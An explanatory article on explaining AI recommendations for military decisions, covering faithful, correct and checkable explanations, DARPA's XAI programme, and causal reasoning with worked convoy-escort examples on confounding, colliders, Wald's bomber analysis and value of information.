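# Explaining AI Recommendations for Military Decisions: Causes, Statistics and What Operators Can Check

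## What does it mean to explain a military recommendation?

A military decision-support tool is software that informs or advises a person who keeps the authority to decide. Armed forces use such tools to sort through sensor data, estimate what an enemy may do next and compare plans. Explaining a tool's output means giving the reasons for it in a form that person can use. The research field that tries to supply those reasons is called explainable AI, or XAI.

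What counts as a reason depends on what the tool produces. Some tools identify objects, for example by drawing a box round a vehicle in a drone image and labelling it a launcher. The US military's Maven began with this sort of work. Other tools forecast, for instance by shading the stretch of road where an attack is likely in the next two days. Others recommend a course of action, such as escorting tomorrow's supply convoy. "Course of action" is the military term for a candidate plan that a commander may choose, reject or change.

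### What a recommendation has to justify

Cox (2021), in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, argued that explaining an observation means saying why something happened, explaining a prediction means saying what may happen and how probable it is, and explaining a recommendation means saying what to do now to make the outcomes people prefer more probable.

An identification is a kind of observation. The reasons for identifying a vehicle in a picture as a launcher are its length, the rails on its back, and how often the sensor shows such a shape when no launcher is there. The reasons for a forecast are mostly patterns, such as six attacks on the same stretch of road in a month, all at dusk. Such a forecast can be quite good even if nobody knows why the pattern holds, but how good depends heavily on the subject. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown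 University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which it finds accurate models and direct observations lacking. A prediction of where a shell will land is of the first kind. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question with some uncertainty that no software can remove.

Even an excellent forecast that an attack on the road is likely does not settle whether to send an escort. An escort might scare the attackers off, offer them a better target, or make no difference. Old records can be misleading about the effect of escorts because commanders tend to send them down the worst roads. Escorted convoys may therefore be attacked more often than unescorted ones even where escorts protect them, a problem statisticians call confounding.

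Cox therefore argues that a rational explanation of a decision must include the options open to the decision-maker, the preferences over outcomes, and a causal model, which describes how the probabilities of those outcomes depend on the choice. It should also state which risks and trade-offs the advice accepts. In an invented example, a commander can send a convoy alone or escort it with two armoured vehicles from a nearby outpost. The convoy has a 20% chance of being lost if it travels alone and a 5% chance with the escort. The outpost has a 2% chance of falling if its vehicles stay and a 6% chance while they are away. The escort therefore reduces the risk to the convoy by 15 percentage points and increases the risk to the outpost by 4 points.

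Whether to send the escort depends on how bad each loss would be. If losing the outpost is *k* times as bad as losing the convoy, and the two losses add up, the expected loss is 0.20 + 0.02*k* without the escort and 0.05 + 0.06*k* with it. The escort is therefore the better choice when *k* is below 3.75. A commander who thinks losing the outpost would be five times as bad as losing the convoy should reject the recommendation, even if they accept all of the tool's facts. If the convoy could also be held back for a day, the commander needs to calculate the expected loss for that option too, including the harm from the fuel shortage at the front.

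For Cox, explaining a recommendation mainly means comparing how the recommended action and each alternative would change the outcome probabilities. Cox thinks users need to understand and accept what goes into the algorithm, but not how it finds the best option. They can gain confidence in the result by simulating the rejected options and seeing them do worse. Cox also wants the system to disclose whether it found the true optimum or only the best plan it could reach in the time available, whether anyone has validated the causal model, and how uncertain the choice of the best option remains.

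This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends almost entirely on the causal model. As Cox acknowledges, a simulation of the rejected options will persuade only someone who already trusts the simulator. Cox's worked example is about splitting an advertising budget between YouTube and Facebook, with sales as the outcome. Even with that dataset, which is better than any that exists on ambushes, different statistical techniques produced somewhat different curves and so led to somewhat different recommended splits.

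### Faithful, correct and checkable explanations

An explanation can have every part on Cox's list and still be false, or be true but unrelated to how the software produced its advice. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the AI system reached its output, even if the output is wrong. It is *correct* if its claims about the world are true, even if they didn't influence the output. It is *checkable* if the user can test its claims with the evidence, skill and time available.

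Suppose the tool recommends escorting the convoy and explains that heavy radio traffic near the road means fighters are gathering. The explanation is faithful, because the software did raise its estimate in response to the radio traffic. But the traffic comes from a wedding, so the explanation is wrong, and the convoy officer can't test it because the intercepts are classified above her clearance.

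Suppose the tool instead justifies the same advice with the claim that the local fighters avoid armoured vehicles. The claim is true, but the software did not use it. The software had learned from old records that staffs usually escort fuel trucks, and a separate text generator added the claim afterwards. The explanation is therefore correct but not faithful. It is also not checkable, because nobody in the convoy can find out before departure what the fighters avoid.

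Or the stated reason might be that the bridge on the safer southern route is down, which leaves only the dangerous road. The officer can check that in ten minutes with a small drone, which shows the bridge standing. The explanation is false, and it is also unfaithful because the software never had any data on bridges. It may still serve the officer better than the other two would have, because she caught the error before acting on it.

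*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) makes a related distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it. A justification gives reasons to think the decision is good, but need not describe the process that produced it. The statement about fighters and armoured vehicles is a justification in this sense. Human staff officers often give justifications, and a commander who gets a sound one may not much care what prompted it.

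*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) goes further and calls faithfulness largely irrelevant to the quality of the decision. It argues that an explanation helps a decision-maker to the extent that it lets them verify the advice. Its main example is a program that determines whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the program only answers yes or no, the user must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also highlights a path, the user can trace the path and quickly see whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the program found it. Computer scientists know a class of problems like this, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

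Fok points out a limitation of the maze example that also applies to the bridge. If the highlighted path runs through a wall, the user knows that this path is bad, but another path may still exist. Similarly, the standing bridge shows that the tool's reason is false, but it doesn't settle whether the advice is right. The southern route may be open, and an escort may still be wise.

A convoy recommendation is also harder to check than a solution to a maze, which can be proved by following the path. An officer could confirm every fact about roads, vehicles and weather without confirming that an escort cuts the risk of loss from 20% to 5%. Fok treats checkability as a matter of degree that varies with the person, the task and the explanation, which seems right. For example, an engineer officer can judge whether a bridge will bear an armoured vehicle, but a supply clerk probably cannot.

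Fok's claim covers only people making individual decisions. The paper says faithful explanations may help people who debug a model or want to know whether it will work elsewhere, and armed forces employ such people too. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 briefing from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, Turek listed developers, who use explanations to refine a system; service members and commanders, who use them to make decisions and justify what they did; and regulators, who want patterns of decisions they can defend. The explanation about radio traffic didn't help the convoy officer, but it would be very useful to a tester because it shows that the software mistakes weddings for ambushes.

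### What people want from an explanation, and what a commander needs

Philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades how people explain things to one another. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on the subject and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

One of Miller's main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the foil. In his example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is just as much a reason to do that.

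Likewise, a commander who asks "Why escort the convoy?" may mean "rather than send it alone", in which case "the road is dangerous" is a fair reply. If the commander means "rather than wait a day", that reply is useless, because danger on the road is also a reason to wait. A good answer cites something that differs between the two options, such as the forward unit running out of fuel tonight. This finding fits closely with Cox's account, which already requires a comparison with the alternatives. It also makes a tool designer's job easier, because answering a contrastive question requires only the differences between two options, not every cause.

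People also select which causes to mention. Miller cites a story about a fatal car crash, only a few paragraphs long, in which a researcher counted more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant. People asked to explain the crash mention one or two. They tend to choose causes that are unusual, recent or deliberate. When they explain why the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, they cite faulty seals and leave out the oxygen in the air. The explosion needed both, but oxygen is there at every launch and the listener knows it. A busy headquarters needs short explanations, but selection can also mislead. The enemy's plan to ambush the convoy is unusual and deliberate, so almost any short explanation will include it. The outpost's loss of its two vehicles is a background fact that tends to be left out, and without it the commander can't see the trade-off they were supposed to weigh.

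The finding that fits military use least well is that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%; she wants to know what she did wrong, or at least why the whole class did badly. People even prefer a simple cause to a more probable one. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, which Miller describes, participants read about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several at once. They favoured the single disease even when they were told how common each disease was and that information made the combination more probable. The information did weaken their preference, and it weakened further when Lombrozo told them the probability of the combination.

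Miller says that referring to probabilities is less effective than referring to causes, although he grants that truth and likelihood matter. That is reasonable for everyday explanations of past events, which he set out to study. But a commander needs an explanation that supports a choice about a future event. In the earlier example, the fighters avoid armoured vehicles. That cause favours an escort whether the escort lowers the risk of losing the convoy by 15 points or by one, but the right decision is probably different in the two cases. At 15 points, the escort is worth sending unless the outpost matters nearly four times as much as the convoy. At one point, it is worth sending only if the outpost matters less than a quarter as much.

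A probability alone is also not enough. A commander told only that escorted convoys have a 95% chance of arriving can't tell whether the figure still holds after a patrol reports that the fighters have acquired anti-tank missiles. A commander who knows that the figure depends on the fighters' fear of armour can see that it is out of date. The probability is still needed to judge whether the cause is strong enough to act on. Lombrozo's results are somewhat encouraging, since her participants did take probabilities into account to a degree when they were shown them.

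Miller observes that if a designer wants an explanation to build trust, a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes work better than the true cause. He notes that the system's goal then differs from the listener's. In a headquarters, the listener is about to risk lives on the advice, so an explanation designed to win agreement would defeat the purpose of asking for one.

### From simulated soldiers to DARPA's programme

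Early medical expert systems of the 1970s could show the rules behind a diagnosis, because their developers had learned that doctors would not accept one without seeing the reasons for it. The military version came from training games. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described *Full Spectrum Command*, a US Army game in which the player commands a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. The player plans a mission, watches it and reviews it afterward. Software breaks each order into smaller tasks. For example, if the order is to clear a building, one squad secures the perimeter while others wait to assault, and the software then divides the assault by floor and room. A player who saw soldiers doing something odd could not easily tell whether the order or the software had caused it.

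So the developers added what they called Explainable AI. The game logged thousands of events per mission, and during the review the player could click on a soldier and pick a question from a menu. The questions covered the platoon's mission and that mission's status, how the platoon had divided itself up, and how many soldiers and how much ammunition it had left. The game answered by filling in sentence templates from the log.

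The system's design almost guaranteed that these answers were faithful, but they could still be of little use to the person asking. Every question on the menu begins with "what" or "how". The system could not answer "Why do I need to secure the perimeter before I assault the building?" because the software contained the order of the tasks but not the reason for it. van Lent and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed giving the software the principles of the domain, so that it could work out the plan from them and retrace the steps on request. An earlier version had also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep players' attention on the platoons and partly because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Nobody could see this mismatch by watching the soldiers move, which is a fairly good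 argument for faithful explanation.

DARPA took up the subject on a larger scale with its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, which it formulated in 2015, began research on in 2017 and closed in 2021 (Gunning, Vorm et al., 2021). By then the software to be explained was machine learning, whose inner workings nobody had written down as rules. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective researchers, listed questions that a user should be able to get answered. They start with "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", and go on to when the system succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct its errors. The intended users were people who depend on the system's decisions, recommendations or actions. DARPA planned to judge explanations by how satisfied users were, how well they could predict the system, whether they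 trusted it appropriately and whether their own decisions improved.

The programme set two test problems. In one, an analyst searches large amounts of video and other data for items of interest, and the system explains why it flagged an item. In the other, an operator reviews what an autonomous vehicle did and decides which tasks to give it next. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe an analyst who receives "recommendations" to look into some activity, but in the terms used here these are closer to identifications. Neither problem required a system to lay out a commander's options and compare their consequences.

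Gunning's questions are also all about the machine: what it did, when it fails and whether it deserves trust. A commander with a convoy to move has reason to ask them, but also has a question about the road, the fighters and the outpost. In 2021, Cox observed that the vast majority of XAI research still dealt with observations, predictions and advice derived from predictions, and had largely not addressed the reasons for decisions.

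## How does a cause differ from a statistical association?

Two things are associated if knowing one helps predict the other. An action has a causal effect on an outcome if taking it changes the outcome's probability compared with not taking it.

Statisticians write association and causation with different symbols. P(attack | escort) is the probability of an attack on a convoy observed to have an escort. P(attack | do(escort)) is the probability of an attack if someone orders an escort, whatever the staff would otherwise have done. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes do(X = x) as setting X from outside and overriding its natural causes. On a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, this means deleting every arrow into X and leaving the others in place.

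The two probabilities can differ widely. In an invented set of records, for example, a headquarters sent out 1,000 convoys, half on dangerous roads and half on safe ones, and its staff assigned most of the escorts to convoys on the dangerous roads.

| Road | Escort | Convoys | Attacks | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| Dangerous | No | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Safe | Yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
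| Safe | No | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| All roads | Yes | 500 | 82 | 16.4% |
| All roads | No | 500 | 46 | 9.2% |

Judging by the totals, escorts nearly double the risk. But on each kind of road the escorted convoys came under attack less often than the others. (The example ignores chance variation, which would matter in real records with only two attacks in a group.)

The totals are misleading because they compare different mixes of roads. Dangerous roads carried 80% of the escorted convoys, so the attack rate with an escort is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. Dangerous roads carried 20% of the unescorted convoys, so the attack rate without an escort is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 4% = 9.2%. Road type is a confounder because it influences both the staff's choice of escort and the chance of an attack.

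To estimate the effect of escorts, an analyst gives both groups the same mix of roads as all 1,000 convoys, which is an even split. The attack rate is then 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% if every convoy has an escort and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 4% = 17% if none does. Escorts therefore reduce the risk by 6 percentage points, even though the raw attack rate was 7.2 points higher for convoys with escorts.

The general rule is called the adjustment formula. For an action x, an outcome y and a confounder z, it is

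P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over all the values of z. The ordinary P(y | x) is the same sum with P(z | x) in place of P(z). That one term is the whole difference between the two. Seeing an escort is evidence that the road is dangerous, but ordering one is not.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who devised the do notation, sorted questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The lowest level is association, such as whether a shop's records show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next is intervention, such as what happens if the shop doubles the price. Old sales data don't settle this, because earlier price rises may have happened in different circumstances. The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns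 what would have happened had something been different, such as whether a headache would have gone away without the aspirin. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels the three levels seeing, doing and imagining.

A convoy officer can ask all three kinds of question. How likely is an attack on that escorted convoy? How likely is an attack on my convoy if I order an escort for it? Would yesterday's convoy have got through without its escort?

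Pearl's central claim is that no amount of information from a lower level can by itself answer a question from a higher one. Data from a million convoys sent out under the same staff habits would only have made the 16.4% and 9.2% more precise. Getting to 11% and 17% required an assumption about what influences what, which the counts don't contain. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) likewise states that each step up the ladder requires stronger assumptions or better data.

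People can easily confuse one level with another. Zhao (2022), in *Integrating Human Reasoning and Machine Learning for Causal Learning*, a talk from the US Naval Postgraduate School about defence applications, listed Pearl's three levels for the problem of finding hacked computers on a network. For the counterfactual level, one slide compares two associations, P(E | C) and P(E | not C), where C means that a computer is hacked and E means that its activity is high. The confusion probably does little harm there, since the analyst only wants to find the hacked machines. For convoys, the same comparison is 16.4% against 9.2%, which would count against sending escorts.

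Association is enough for much military work. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for auditing the commitments AI agents make, lists prediction, screening and pattern discovery among the proper uses of association, but adds that association alone cannot authorise an intervention. Identifying a launcher in a drone image requires only a reliable link between certain shapes and launchers, because labelling a vehicle does not change it.

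Forecasts can also rely on a statistical association as long as conditions stay the same. Suppose a field hospital sees a convoy leave with an escort and doesn't know its route. The hospital should prepare for a 16.4% chance of an attack, rather than the causal figure of 11%. But if the commander then orders an escort for every convoy, the attack rate among escorted convoys will fall to about 11%, and the hospital's forecast will be too high because the order changed the habit on which it depended.

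The vocabulary of statistics can make an association sound like a cause. Cox gives the example of a dataset in which fathers' heights "explain" about 7.5% of the variance in the heights of their adult children. A father's height helps predict his child's height, but it would do so even if only the mother's height had any effect and tall men tended to marry tall women. Similarly, if enemy radio traffic "explains" 40% of the variation in attacks, jamming the radios might still have no effect on attacks.

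### What the adjustment takes for granted

The figures of 11% and 17% are causal effects only if no other confounder remains after the analyst separates the roads. Pearl analyzes a diagram of exactly this form, with one variable influencing both the action and the outcome, and concludes that the data can neither refute nor support its assumptions. Trust in those assumptions therefore has to come from outside the data.

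Suppose that escort crews prefer to drive by day and that fighters prefer to attack at night. The 500 convoys on dangerous roads might then divide like this:

| Dangerous roads | Escorted | Unescorted |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 300 convoys, 30 attacks (10%) | 50 convoys, 5 attacks (10%) |
| Night | 100 convoys, 50 attacks (50%) | 50 convoys, 25 attacks (50%) |

The totals are the same as before, 80 attacks on 400 escorted convoys and 30 on 100 unescorted ones, but now the escorts have no effect on these roads. The gap between 20% and 30% comes entirely from the hour of travel. If a tool's records lacked the hour, its explanation for its advice would be that escorts cut attacks by a third, and no test on those records would expose the mistake.

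Something similar seems to have happened in the Second World War. According to *Lurking third variables*, a set of worked answers from a university statistics course for astronomers, a US Air Force regression found that bombing was *more* accurate when more enemy fighters were present. The regression had left out cloud. In cloudy weather, the fighters could not find the bombers and stayed on the ground, while the bombers had trouble finding their targets. In clear weather, the fighters took off and the bombers could see their targets.

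That result was absurd enough to make someone look for the hidden variable. A finding that escorts reduce attacks would probably get less scrutiny because it fits what most officers already believe, but a hidden variable could make it wrong too.

A partial remedy is to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain away an association. *The Sensitivity of Linear Regression Coefficients' Confidence Limits* (Hosman, Hansen and Holland, 2010) gives methods for adjusting an estimate and its margin of error for a variable that the analyst left out. In the table above, darkness wipes out the escort's apparent benefit because attacks are five times as common at night and unescorted convoys travel at night twice as often as escorted ones. The analyst cannot test the assumption that there is no hidden confounder, but a transport officer may well know whether differences that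 large are realistic.

Tossing a coin to decide whether each convoy gets protection would be a better remedy. The result doesn't depend on the road, the hour or anything else that influences attacks, so this removes even the confounders that nobody has thought of. But it would also leave some convoys unprotected on bad roads.

### When adjusting makes the answer worse

An analyst should not adjust for everything on record. The day and night table shows why if we keep every number but change "night" to "fighters took up positions by the road" and "day" to "they did not".

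The escort now comes first in the chain of events. Fighters took up positions against half of the unescorted convoys but only a quarter of the escorted ones, perhaps because their lookouts saw the armour. Ordering an escort cuts the attack rate from 30% to 20% by making fighters less likely to take up positions. Escorted and unescorted convoys were attacked at the same rate when fighters were in position (50%) and when they were not (10%). An analyst who adjusts for the fighters' positions therefore removes the escort's effect and wrongly concludes that escorts are useless.

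The same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the right answer for darkness and the wrong one for the fighters' positions, because one arrow points the other way. Darkness influences whether a convoy gets an escort, while the escort influences whether fighters take up positions. No statistical test on these three columns can distinguish the two cases, but anyone who knows how convoys work can. This is a strong reason for a tool to show its user the arrows it assumes as well as its estimates.

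Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for. The analyst must leave out any variable the action influences, and must block every path that leads from the action back through its own causes to the outcome. Once someone has drawn the causal diagram, a simple algorithm can apply the rule.

Adjusting for a common effect of the action and the outcome creates a different kind of error. Suppose the headquarters studies only the dangerous-road convoys that arrived late. Every attack makes a convoy late. Armoured vehicles are slow, so half of the escorted convoys that escaped attack were late too, compared with a tenth of the unescorted ones. There are therefore 240 late convoys with an escort, of which 80 were attacked (33%), and 37 without, of which 30 were attacked (81%). The escort appears to cut the risk by 48 points, but if road type is the only confounder,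 it really cuts it by 10.

Armoured vehicles can explain why a convoy is late, so a late convoy without them probably ran into trouble. Causal modellers call lateness a collider because arrows from two causes meet there in a causal diagram. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, notes that selecting cases by the value of a collider typically creates a correlation between its causes, even if they are independent.

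### Wald's bombers

Events often select a sample on a common effect without anyone intending it. The standard example is the bombers that returned from missions in the Second World War with many holes in some areas and almost none in others. *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) considers the ordinary causal explanations for this pattern, including the idea that the aircraft's shape steers the bullets, and rejects them all. The pattern arises because the sample contains only bombers that survived.

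The mathematician Abraham Wald worked on the problem for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), the Center for Naval Analyses' reprint of his wartime memoranda, includes an example with invented data. In the example, 359 of 400 bombers return, with 202 hits between them. The fuselage has 78 of the hits and the engines have 39, which at first sight suggests armouring the fuselage.

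Wald compared each part's share of the hits on returning planes with its share of the exposed area. The engines made up 27% of the area but took only 19% of the hits, while the fuselage made up 35% of the area and took 39% of the hits. If enemy fire lands in proportion to area, some engine hits are missing because the planes that took them went down.

To calculate how often a hit to each part brings a plane down, Wald first estimated that a plane survives a single hit 85% of the time. He based this on the number of planes lost and the numbers that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, assuming that earlier hits don't make later ones more deadly. He then multiplied the 85% by the ratio of a part's share of hits to its share of area. For the engines this gives 0.193 / 0.269 × 0.85, or 61%, so 39% of engine hits bring the plane down. The same calculation shows that 5% of fuselage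 hits do.

Wald said explicitly that the returning planes alone could not settle the matter. If all their hits are in one area, the enemy may never hit the other area, or every hit there may be fatal. He also needed to know where shots land, which could be learned from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. Analysts later applied Wald's method to data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

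Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of the popular version, in which Wald tells the generals to armour the engines. The memoranda are technical, and one says only that such results can guide where to place armour. The evidence that the military had leaned towards protecting the parts with the most holes is a later recollection by W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on the group.

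Convoy records can have the same gap. If the convoys that fared worst never filed a report, a tool trained on the reports will underestimate the danger of whatever destroyed those convoys.

### What the averages leave open about one convoy

Suppose an escorted convoy travels a dangerous road safely and its commander says the escort saved it. Even if the records are complete and the adjustment is right, so that escorts do lower the attack rate on such roads from 30% to 20%, it doesn't follow that the escort saved this convoy.

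It is a claim about two outcomes for the same convoy, and nobody ever observes both. A convoy might come under attack either way, in neither case, only without an escort, or only with one. In the last case the escort provokes the attack, for example because fighters want to destroy armoured vehicles. Many different mixes of these types fit the same averages. Here are the two extremes for 100 convoys on dangerous roads:

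| Type of convoy | If escorts never provoke attacks | If escorts provoke as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Attack either way | 20 | 0 |
| Attack only without an escort | 10 | 30 |
| Attack only with an escort | 0 | 20 |
| No attack either way | 70 | 50 |

In both columns there are 20 attacks if every convoy has an escort and 30 if none does. But the share of convoys that an escort would save from attack is 10% in one column and 30% in the other, and any share in between is also possible. Even a perfect experiment would not narrow this range, because no convoy can make the same trip both with and without an escort. Pearl makes this point about drug trials, where nobody can rerun the trial on people who took the drug to see what would have happened without it.

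Tian and Pearl derived the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013). *Causality in the Can* (2024) gives them in full and applies them to diet cola and body fat. For the convoys, the lower limit is the chance of escaping attack with an escort minus the chance without one, or 80% − 70% = 10%. The upper limit is the chance of an attack without an escort, which is 30%. The full formulas also include terms based on the observational records, but these don't narrow the range here.

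The commander's claim concerns an escorted convoy that came through. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) defines the relevant quantity, the probability of necessity, as the chance that the treatment was necessary for the outcome that followed it. Of every 100 escorted convoys, 80 come through, and the escort saved between 10 and 30 of those. The probability that the escort saved this convoy is therefore between 12.5% and 37.5%, so the claim is more likely false than true.

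For an escorted convoy that did come under attack, the corresponding question is whether the escort drew the attack. Given only the averages, that could be true of anywhere from 0 to all 20 of these convoys, so the probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.

*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that additional causal knowledge can narrow these ranges, even when it is incomplete. If escorts never provoke attacks, only the left-hand column is possible, and the probability that the escort saved the commander's convoy is exactly 12.5%. Tian and Pearl call this kind of assumption monotonicity. Whether it holds depends on what the fighters want. An intelligence officer may know that from captured orders or interrogations, but no one can infer it from the attack rates.

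This matters little to an officer deciding about tomorrow's convoy, who needs the 20% and the 30%, but it matters a great deal to an inquiry into a convoy that fighters attacked after an officer refused it an escort. Pearl describes a test from civil courts, which hold a defendant responsible if the injury would more likely than not have been avoided but for what the defendant did. An escort would have saved between 10 and 30 of every 30 such convoys (33% to 100%). If escorts never provoke attacks, the figure is 33% and the officer is not responsible under this test. If escorts provoke attacks on more than 5 convoys in every 100, the figure is above 50% and the officer is responsible.

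## How does a causal model turn an action into a reason?

In the invented convoy records, an escort cuts the chance of an attack on dangerous roads from 30% to 20%. This causal effect alone isn't a reason to send an escort, because the resources it uses might be worth more than the losses it prevents. An advice tool also needs the officer's options and a measure of how bad each outcome would be. Decision analysts often combine these in an influence diagram.

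### From a graph to a recommendation

*An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) defines an influence diagram as a graph of nodes and arrows with no loops. Chance nodes represent uncertain quantities, decision nodes represent choices, and value nodes represent consequences. The convoy diagram has two chance nodes (the type of road and whether fighters attack), one decision node (escort or no escort) and one value node (the loss).

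Arrows run from the road and the escort to the attack, because both change its probability. Arrows also run from the attack and the escort to the loss, because each adds to it. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) explains that, in a diagram with causal arrows, an arrow into a value node means a direct influence on the value. An arrow into a decision node instead shows what the decision-maker knows when choosing. The diagram should therefore have an arrow from the road to the escort decision only if the officer knows which type of road the convoy will take.

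Each chance node has a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The table for the attack has four rows: 20% with an escort and 30% without one on a dangerous road, and 2% with an escort and 4% without one on a safe road. These have to be causal rates rather than the misleading raw totals.

Suppose an attack means a loss of 100 units and an escort means a loss of 8. The expected loss of an option is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

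| Road | Expected loss with an escort | Expected loss without | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.20 × 100 + 8 = 28 | 0.30 × 100 = 30 | Escort |
| Safe | 0.02 × 100 + 8 = 10 | 0.04 × 100 = 4 | No escort |

For a convoy on a dangerous road, these numbers support the following explanation:

> Send the escort. On dangerous roads like this one, an escort lowers the chance of an attack from 30% to 20%. An attack would cost 100 units, so the escort saves 10 units on average and costs 8. If you have reason to think it lowers the chance by less than 8 percentage points here, send the convoy alone.

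The explanation is faithful, because the software used these figures and nothing else. It is correct only if the figures are.

Recent proposals for military assistants call for parts of this. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes an assistant that suggests resupply routes, lists the advantages and risks of each, and gives a justification that the user can trace to the data sources. An officer could use such a trace to find the report that described the road as dangerous, but not to find the 10-point drop, which is in no report because someone has to estimate it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) comes closer because it calls for the system to justify how it derived each predicted outcome.

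### Where the advice reverses

An escort is worth sending when the drop in the chance of an attack, multiplied by the cost of an attack, is greater than the cost of the escort. If an attack costs 100 units, an escort costs 8, and the drop is 10 percentage points, the advice is to send the escort. Changing one estimate at a time, the advice reverses if the drop is less than 8 points, an attack costs less than 80 units, or an escort costs more than 10. All three reversal points are within 25% of the estimates, so this is a close call, and an officer who heard only "send the escort" would not know that.

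The advice for safe roads is much firmer. Fighters attack only 4% of unescorted convoys there, so even an escort that prevented every attack would save 4 units and cost 8. An officer can therefore agree to send this convoy alone, however effective she thinks escorts are. To disagree, she would have to doubt that the road is safe or that the costs are right.

Reversal points also help when conditions change. If a fuel shortage raises the cost of an escort from 8 units to 12, the officer can see at once that the convoy on the dangerous road should go alone, even if the records contain no fuel shortages. Cox considers it a major advantage of causal models that they can support advice in new conditions without new training data. This works only if the causal rates still hold, as they probably would in a fuel shortage.

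### What to check first

Now suppose the officer doesn't know which type of road the convoy will take, and both are equally likely. There are four possible strategies:

| Strategy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Never escort | 17 |
| Always escort | 19 |
| Escort only on a dangerous road | 16 |
| Escort only on a safe road | 20 |

The last two are open to her only if she finds out the road type first. Without that knowledge, her best choice is to send no escort, which has an expected loss of 17. Knowing the road type lowers her expected loss to 16, so she shouldn't spend more than 1 unit on finding it out.

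The unit comes entirely from the cases where the road turns out to be dangerous and she changes her mind. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) works through a similar calculation and concludes that, in general, information is worth nothing if the best action would be the same whatever it revealed.

An unknown can greatly change the expected loss and still not be the first thing to check. Suppose the officer is also unsure how large the loss from an attack would be, with 70 and 130 units equally likely. The expected loss without an escort is 11.9 in the first case and 22.1 in the second, but as long as she doesn't know the road type, sending no escort is the better choice in both. Learning the size of the loss would not change her decision, so it is worth nothing, and she should check the road first.

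If the road turns out to be dangerous, the decision depends on the cost. The escort is a mistake at 70 units and clearly right at 130, so learning the cost is then worth half a unit. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), which uses the value of information to rank uncertain inputs, notes that learning several inputs together can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. Here, learning both facts is worth 1.25 units, although learning about the road alone is worth 1 and learning the cost alone is worth nothing.

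These values are upper limits because they assume that the check is always right. Suppose a scout identifies either type of road correctly 80% of the time. An escort is worthwhile only if the road is more than 75% likely to be dangerous, and a report of danger from this scout puts the probability just above that threshold. This scout's report is worth 0.2 units. A report from a scout who is right 75% of the time or less is worth nothing, because it should not change the decision.

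### When one decision affects the next

Suppose the escort vehicles need a day of repairs after each trip, so the officer can escort today's convoy or tomorrow's but not both. Both convoys will take dangerous roads. Tomorrow's carries ammunition, and an attack on it would cause a loss of 200 units. An escort would save 2 units today (10 minus 8) and 12 tomorrow (20 minus 8). Today's convoy should now go alone, although nothing about it has changed, so an explanation of today's advice needs to include tomorrow's convoy.

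Analysts model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the world is in some state, such as "vehicles ready, ammunition convoy due". The chosen action causes an immediate loss and changes the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state, chosen to minimise the expected loss over the whole period.

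In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the decision-maker can't see the true state and has to infer it from signals. Suppose every convoy uses the same road, which is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and the first convoy goes without an escort. If fighters attack it, the probability that the road is dangerous rises from 50% to 88%, and the next convoy should have an escort. If they don't, it falls to 42%, and the next convoy should also go without one.

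These models are closer to real operations but much harder to solve. Cox notes that for some POMDPs with no end date, no algorithm can determine whether a best policy exists. For many others the search takes too long, so the tool has to recommend the best plan it has found by the time the commander must act.

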